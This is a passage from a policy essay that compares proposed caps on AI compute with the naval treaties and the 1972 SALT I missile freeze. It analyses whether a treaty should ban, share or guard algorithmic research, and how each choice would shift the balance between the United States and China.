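A navy with three-fifths of its rival's tonnage could not catch up through better design, and Japan didn't rely on design alone. A state with three-fifths of its rival's chips could catch up by keeping better methods secret for some months. A 9 to 1 ratio in chips is safer from this kind of reversal than the 5 to 3 naval ratio, because the weaker state would need a private lead of years to cancel it. Moderate cheating would matter less for AI than for ships, because a fifth more chips would give the same advantage as only a few months of research.

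Design improvements also reached a fleet slowly. A battleship normally served for twenty years before it could be replaced, and the treaty barred most navies from changing its guns or side armour in the meantime. Owners could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship, but little else, so better design could do almost nothing for existing battleships. Reeves got his result on *Langley* by changing what the crew did, without altering the ship. Similarly, the owner of a better AI training method can use it on every suitable chip it has, usually within months, so one advance can upgrade much of a frozen stock at once.

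Unlike a better cruiser, a better AI system may speed up the research that produces its successor.

The Washington negotiators expected technology to change, and asked the United States to arrange a conference eight years after the treaty took effect to consider amendments. Warships would have improved by about 50% in that time. At g = 2, AI would improve as much in seven months.

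## Multiple warheads under the 1972 missile launcher freeze

Warships improved so slowly that better design did little to change the naval ratios. Nuclear missiles are a closer match for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, but by 1985 multiple warheads had let the average Soviet land-based missile hit more than four times as many targets.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the freeze, called the Interim Agreement, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It limited missile launchers for five years. It was part of SALT I, a package named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that also included an agreement restricting missile defences.

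### What the two governments froze

The Interim Agreement counted launchers, meaning the silos that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the launch tubes on submarines. The limits in the table come from Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), which reproduces the agreement's text.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
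| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |

A side could add submarine launchers only by dismantling the same number of older launchers. The Soviet Union therefore kept 38% more launchers than the United States.

The agreement did not limit bombers, and the Americans had far more of them. It also let both sides replace old missiles with better ones, provided they did not increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15% or convert silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones. The two delegations never agreed on what counted as a heavy missile.

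Above all, the agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) in 1970. A missile with MIRVs releases several warheads in flight and sends each to a different target, so one launcher can hit as many targets as several launchers of single-warhead missiles.

American negotiators accepted fewer launchers partly because of this lead. *SALT II*, the Pentagon's official history from the OSD Historical Office, describes the higher Soviet numbers as compensation for American advantages in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, gave the same explanation in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* and added the American lead in bombers. Supporters also argued that the Soviet Union would have built even more without a deal, according to a National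 Institute for Public Policy summary of the debate (2022).

The Americans accepted a smaller frozen stock of launchers because they had better multiple-warhead technology, much as a country with better algorithms might accept a smaller stock of compute. The launcher limits would last as long as the agreement did, but the agreement did not protect the American lead in technology.

### How the American lead ran out

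Soviet engineers started work on their own MIRVed missiles in 1969 and 1970, before the signing. The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs successfully in August 1973 and deployed them in 1974, about four years after the United States.

*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) gives yearly Soviet figures from the papers of a Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. The next table uses them to estimate how many separate targets each side's ICBMs could strike. The Soviet columns leave out the oldest missiles and count a missile that scattered three warheads around one target as striking one target. The American figures for 1973 and 1985 assume three warheads on each Minuteman III, the American MIRVed ICBM.

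| Year | Soviet ICBMs | Targets they could strike | American ICBMs | Targets they could strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 1,251 | 1,251 | 1,054 | about 1,750 |
| 1975 | 1,264 | about 1,700 | 1,054 | about 2,200 |
| 1976 | 1,416 | about 2,500 | 1,054 | about 2,200 |
| 1978 | 1,416 | about 3,600 | 1,054 | about 2,200 |
| 1985 | 1,397 | about 6,100 | just over 1,000 | about 2,100 |

The American lead in MIRVs more than made up for the shortage of silos until about 1975. By 1976 the Soviet ICBM force could strike more targets than the American one, and by 1985 it could strike nearly three times as many, although the number of Soviet missiles had risen by only 12% since 1973.

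These figures cover only ICBMs. The United States also had MIRVs on its submarines and, according to Podvig, kept its lead in total strategic warheads.

### Why the ratio went past the launcher ratio

The same multiplication that gives effective compute works here:

warheads = launchers × warheads per launcher

In this comparison, launchers correspond to chips and MIRVs to algorithms. The Soviet advantage in ICBM forces reached 2.9 to 1 because Soviet missiles were larger. If MIRVs had multiplied both sides' forces equally, that advantage would have returned to the launcher ratio of between 1.2 and 1.4 to 1 once the Soviet Union had caught up.

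A missile's throw-weight is the weight it can carry towards its targets, including the warheads and the equipment that releases them. The largest Soviet missiles had about eight times the throw-weight of a Minuteman III. Before MIRVs, this extra capacity had limited value because a missile could use it only to carry one enormous bomb. Some R-36 missiles, which the Americans called the SS-9, carried a single warhead equal to 20 million tons of TNT. Most of their replacements, the R-36M or SS-18, carried eight or ten smaller warheads. Smaller Soviet missiles carried four or six, compared with three on a Minuteman III.

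MIRVs therefore helped the side with larger missiles more, just as a scale-dependent algorithm helps the side with larger training runs more. Throw-weight was a better measure of the frozen stock than the number of launchers, and the Soviet lead was much larger in throw-weight than in launchers. American officials knew this in 1972, but the agreement restricted throw-weight only through loose limits on silos and heavy missiles.

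Those limits allowed substantial growth. The Soviet Union put the new SS-19 into silos built for the older SS-11. William Colby, the director of the CIA, told President Ford's advisers in 1974 that the new missile had twice the throw-weight of the old one. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, put the increase at three or four times for the new Soviet missiles generally. This hardware upgrade was separate from MIRVs and resembled swapping in faster chips under a cap on the number of chips.

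### Equal launchers and the Vladivostok ceilings

Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal launcher numbers before the Soviet Union had tested a MIRV. In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 for his amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to a lower level than Soviet ones. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) shows that Jackson described equality in several ways during the debate, sometimes as equal numbers of launchers and sometimes as numbers adjusted for throw-weight.

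American officials also considered limiting MIRVs directly. In spring 1973 the United States had 350 MIRVed Minuteman missiles and the Soviet Union had none. Kissinger favoured an agreement to freeze MIRVed ICBMs at those numbers, but the Pentagon wanted equal launcher totals first. The OSD Historical Office concludes that after the Soviet test in August, there was no chance that Moscow would accept a freeze that preserved the American lead.

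The Americans then proposed equal throw-weight for MIRVed ICBMs, which the Soviet government rejected in the summer of 1974. In October Brezhnev offered 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. Kissinger told Ford that the extra 200 had no strategic value and that the United States planned to have only 1,976 launchers. But he expected a bad political reaction at home to unequal numbers, so he advised Ford to insist on equality.

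Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be MIRVed missiles. They did not cap throw-weight or warheads per missile, so the side with larger missiles could still deploy more warheads under the same ceiling. Lambeth (1975) calculated in *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat* that the Soviet Union might eventually have 7,800 warheads, about six per missile, if it put MIRVs on as many ICBMs as the deal allowed. Filling the same allowance with Minuteman IIIs would have given the United States 3,960.

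Schlesinger had spent the year demanding limits on throw-weight, but he accepted the deal because it also let the United States build larger missiles. The two countries did not cap warheads on individual missiles until SALT II, which they signed in 1979 and the Senate never ratified. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*, that treaty allowed ten warheads on the SS-18, a missile the Soviet Union had tested with fourteen.

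### Whether the Soviet advantage mattered

The United States feared that the Soviet Union could destroy its ICBMs in their silos. An attacker would want to send two warheads to each silo, in case one failed or missed. If both sides have 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, an attacker that fires all of them can destroy only 500 silos. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and have 333 left. Kissinger concluded that MIRVs had made treaties based on launcher numbers obsolete, because the side that struck first would have the advantage even if the two forces were equal.

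A technology that both sides share can upset the balance between them without changing the ratio of their forces, if it makes attacking first more rewarding.

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, thought the Soviet Union would exploit its advantage politically even if it never attacked. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in a biography of him, describes the crisis he imagined. Soviet missiles would destroy the American ICBMs, and the president could then either surrender or attack Soviet cities, knowing that American cities would be next. Nitze believed the prospect of this choice would make Soviet leaders bolder and American presidents more timid.

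Many officials disagreed at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought such a strike would be extremely difficult, and Kissinger asked in 1973 what difference it made if ICBMs were vulnerable while submarines and bombers could survive. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that the submarines and bombers alone could destroy over 70% of the Soviet economy's value.

Soviet documents support the sceptics. American intelligence had estimated that the improved Soviet missiles would land within about 220 to 280 metres of their targets on average, but Soviet planners put the figure at 350 to 400 metres. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force's ability to destroy silos barely reached in 1991 the level American analysts thought it had reached ten years earlier. He argues that Soviet planners wanted more warheads mainly so that enough would survive an American attack. According to interviews published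 in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the Soviet high command saw that American silos were poorly protected and close together, and inferred that the missiles in them were meant for a first strike.

Scholars disagree about more than missile accuracy. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* summarises the mainstream theory that extra weapons bring no advantage once both sides can retaliate with devastating force. In *The Revolution that Failed*, Brendan Rittenhouse Green challenges this theory by asking why the two powers, and especially the United States, kept competing so hard in the 1970s. John Maurer argues that American leaders used the talks partly to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was stronger. On that reading, leaving MIRVs unrestricted was part of the plan,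 though *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* calls it a mistake and blames SALT I for spurring the arms race.

Podvig's evidence is the strongest on the narrow military question, because he could check the American estimates against Soviet records. Those estimates were wrong, but alarm about the Soviet ICBMs still helped produce a large new American missile, a more accurate submarine missile and eventually Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. A compute cap could come under the same strain if one government merely believed that its rival's algorithms had pulled ahead.

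### Where missiles differ from AI

MIRVs were a single invention with a limited payoff, since a missile can carry only so many warheads. The Soviet Union closed the gap within a few years because it had no second invention of the same kind to copy. A steady stream of new methods, as in the r × g^L model, would have preserved the American lead in methods.

The pace was also much slower. Soviet ICBMs went from one target per missile to 4.4 in about eleven years, or 14% a year. At g = 2, AI would make the same gain in just over two years. The American advantage in targets per ICBM never exceeded about twofold. An AI laboratory would get an advantage that size from a private lead of one year.

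Missiles were also easier to monitor than new AI training methods, which have no equivalent of a flight test that outsiders can observe. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite and follow its flight tests. The Americans proposed to count every missile of a type as carrying multiple warheads (MIRVs) once the Soviet Union had tested that type with them, so they would not need to look inside the nose cones.

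Only two countries were competing at this level, and each watched the other closely. AI has several leading developers in each country, their staff change jobs, and rivals can query their products, so a method as valuable as MIRVs would probably spread in less than four years.

Even with so much to observe, American analysts overestimated how large the Soviet force would become. In 1974 they predicted between 7,000 and 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Podvig's figures imply about 6,450, even counting every warhead on the missiles that scattered three around one target.

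## Restricting, sharing or guarding algorithms under a cap

The 1972 missile freeze did not restrict multiple warheads, nor did the naval treaties restrict improvements in ship design. A compute cap could likewise leave algorithms unrestricted, or it could include terms on them. The two governments might agree to stop algorithmic research or to share its results. Either could also guard its own methods without the other's agreement.

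### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues, who published MIRI's draft treaty in November 2025, would restrict research because they don't think a limit on training runs could last without such restrictions. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. Progress can also be sudden. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability 7.2-fold, about two years' progress at the usual rate. An approach other than deep learning might need so little compute that no limit would affect it.

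The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training across scattered sites, which could escape inspectors, on better AI chips, and on AI approaches other than machine learning. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. An international office would sort the restricted work into controlled research, which it would monitor, and banned research, which governments would have to prevent. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

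Inspectors would rely on people more than machines. The United States and China would interview researchers, keep track of where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in organisations that might break the rules. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Either government could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself, unless the suspected country loses its vote.

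MIRI also suggests restricting training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a list of algorithms that existed before the treaty. An inspector who found a new method in such a run would then have evidence of illegal research. A cheat could use a secret method openly only in runs below 10^22 FLOP, where the method would need to be 100 times as efficient to match a run at the 10^24 ceiling. A small hidden cluster would work better, because sixteen H100s could do 10^22 FLOP in about a week and half the compute of the largest legal run in a year.

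The main weakness of a research ban is research done on small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, from auditors to sting operations. Scher accepts that about half of Barnett's 36 innovations used an amount of hardware that is "effectively undetectable". He also thinks AI research would be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections anywhere, but none has ever done so.

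Scher replies that anyone hoping to push the frontier would have to test ideas at larger scale, which takes more chips and is easier to notice. Few people have the necessary skills. The draft treaty puts the technical staff of the leading companies at about 5,000, and quotes an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute for a frontier model. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. A ban would be less reliable if AI systems did the research, because they are easy to copy and harder to find than people.

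The remaining few per cent could matter a lot for parity, because nobody would be copying it. Suppose one state secretly keeps up a tenth of its former effort and the other stops completely. If research speed rises with the square root of effort, as Parrack's estimates imply, the cheat's methods improve at about a third of the old pace. If g was 2 before the ban, they would be 2.4 times as efficient after four years, and the advantage would keep growing. In open competition at the same g, a steady seven-month lead gives an advantage of only 1.5 times. So a ban that one side breaks could upset parity more than no ban would. The cheat couldn't use its methods in declared data centres while it remained in the treaty, but on the day it left, it could use them on every suitable chip it owned.

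### Sharing algorithms

A treaty could instead require each side to share its new methods with the other. The closest existing proposal is the AI Futures Project's Plan A. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes it as a plan in which both countries would train models only in audited clusters during a pause and make their research transparent.

Sharing algorithms would bring the diffusion lag close to zero, so the ratio of effective compute would return to the ratio of hardware unless a new design helped large runs more than small ones.

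Sharing algorithms would also bring both sides to dangerous capabilities sooner. Suppose that the two countries' ideas together double efficiency each year, that three-quarters of them come from the larger side, and that none overlap. With sharing, both sides would reach a capability that requires an eightfold gain in efficiency after three years. Without sharing, and with both training at the same compute ceiling, the larger side would need four years and the smaller side twelve. In practice, researchers would find some of the same ideas independently, so sharing would save less time. Shared methods are also more likely to leak. Scher and colleagues already expect that a halt by the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

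Sharing weakens the reason to invent as well. A government that had to hand over every discovery could not gain a lead from research, so it might spend less and wait for the other side's results. This would slow progress, which people worried about dangerous AI might welcome. But a government could hand over its ordinary ideas and keep the best for later. Inspectors might spot an undeclared method in an audited run, but they could not spot one that nobody had used yet.

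*Agreements Have a Clock* cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a state to attack. In the paper's own model, evenly matched rivals also have less time to respond when one of them cheats. A follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring it from trying then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The model lets compute grow during the pause, so these times don't carry over to a freeze on the stock of compute. Under a per-run ceiling, though, sharing algorithms would make the two sides' best models nearly equal, and neither would have a lead to protect it while it reacted.

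Shared research would at least show both governments how fast algorithms were improving, which they would need to know if they had agreed to lower the cap each year.

### Guarding methods

Parrack argues that the American lead in AI is "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight by stealing model weights, copying algorithmic secrets or distilling American models. Citing RAND, he says the leading laboratories are not on track to withstand a hostile state and would probably need help to do so. He argues for slowing down partly because it would give the laboratories time to improve their security.

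Under a cap, this argument is strongest for weights. If a treaty banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, nobody could legally repeat an earlier run that used 10^26. At g = 2, legal runs would need more than six years of progress to match the resulting model, so a state that stole its weights would gain that progress at once. Protecting the weights keeps the balance both sides accepted when they signed.

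Protecting ideas shifts the balance by lengthening the lag. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models would trail by about twice as much if they could not follow American advances, though part of that gap comes from having fewer chips. At g = 2, if a lead in methods grew to two years, the leader would get four times as much from each chip. If neither side learned anything from the other, the lead could grow without limit.

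Strong secrecy would also make it very hard for either government to judge the other's progress. American analysts misjudged the accuracy of Soviet missiles even though they could follow the flight tests, and a sealed laboratory would give them nothing comparable to observe. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A government that could not see the other's progress might assume the worst and leave the treaty early. Secrecy would undermine a research ban too, since the laboratories most worth inspecting would be the least willing to admit foreign auditors.

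Some technical tools might let governments check each other without revealing secrets. Scher describes an AI system that would scan a laboratory's code and show inspectors only whether it contained banned research. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss secure areas inside chips where one country could test another's model without seeing its weights. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a capable state, and that most of the methods they review need years of development.

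They also note that the United States might not need a treaty for a while. If it kept its lead through strong export controls on chips and very strong security for model weights, it could control frontier AI through its own laws. American efforts to secure laboratories during negotiations might therefore look to Beijing like preparation for doing without a deal.

### The same four years under both caps

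The table compares the options four years after signing, using the assumptions from the sharing example. Combined research doubles efficiency each year (g = 2), the larger side supplies three-quarters of the ideas, and the two sides' ideas don't overlap. Each side's efficiency starts at 1. The rows for a broken ban assume that the cheat keeps up a tenth of its former research effort and already uses its secret methods on all its chips.

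| What the parties do | Larger side's efficiency | Smaller side's efficiency | Larger to smaller, runs at a common ceiling | Larger to smaller, stocks frozen at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No terms on algorithms, seven-month lag | 14 | 12 | 1.2 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Ban research, both obey | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Ban research, larger side cheats | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| Ban research, smaller side cheats | 1 | 2.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
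| Share everything | 16 | 16 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Guard everything successfully | 8 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 36 to 1 |

A ban that every state obeys and full sharing produce the same ratios of effective compute between states, but with sharing each chip does 16 times as much. People who want a cap mainly to prevent dangerous AI should therefore prefer the ban, and so should a smaller state that fears the absolute gap. If two states hold chip stocks of 9 and 1, the gap stays at 8 units of effective compute under the ban and grows to 128 with sharing.

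Guarding algorithms upsets parity most under either cap. Governments are also most likely to drift into it, because it needs no agreement, and MacCarthy reports that both governments are already moving to restrict access to their best models. The 4 to 1 figure is probably too high, since some ideas would leak and both sides would discover others independently. The ratio would be higher if algorithms improved faster. At g = 3, complete secrecy would give 9 to 1 between runs at a common ceiling and 81 to 1 between the frozen stocks.

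### What the smaller side would accept

China also has to want the deal. Goldstein and Salib predict that it will refuse permanent second place. In October 2026 they argued that Washington should be prepared to threaten throttling (holding back China's AI) and should offer to give up throttling in return for a mutual slowdown.

Beijing's public response that autumn fits their premise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slower pace, along with tighter export controls and action against distillation. According to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, China's foreign ministry dismissed his essay as fearmongering, and the newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. The article adds that China is building power stations much faster than the United States, so a ceiling now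 would constrain China just as its advantages were becoming clearer.

If American chip production is about 50 times China's, as 80,000 Hours estimates, China would fall further behind without American chips, so the threat to cut them off might make a freeze at 9 to 1 look attractive. But the threat would also give China a reason to build up its own chip industry before signing. And a state that accepts second place under pressure may not accept it for long, as Japan's departure from the Washington treaty showed.

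The rules on algorithms could change how China feels about being second. Banning research on top of a 9 to 1 freeze on compute stocks would be the worst combination for China, because it could never legally narrow the gap. If both countries guarded their algorithms, China could still make a private breakthrough, but it would lose access to American models and methods, which have helped it keep up. If they shared their algorithms, China would still have less effective compute, but it would get three-quarters of its new ideas from the United States.

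Equal compute caps would answer the objection more directly, but only if both sides also shared their algorithms or obeyed a ban on new ones. Otherwise, the side with better algorithms would still train better new models.

Sharing might also be a concession that the United States could accept in exchange for a stock freeze. In the table, it lowers the American advantage only from 11 to 1 to 9 to 1, and it gives American laboratories slightly better methods. The concession is larger when research is faster. At g = 10, the United States would give up an 18 to 1 advantage for the same 9 to 1, and both countries would reach any dangerous capability sooner.
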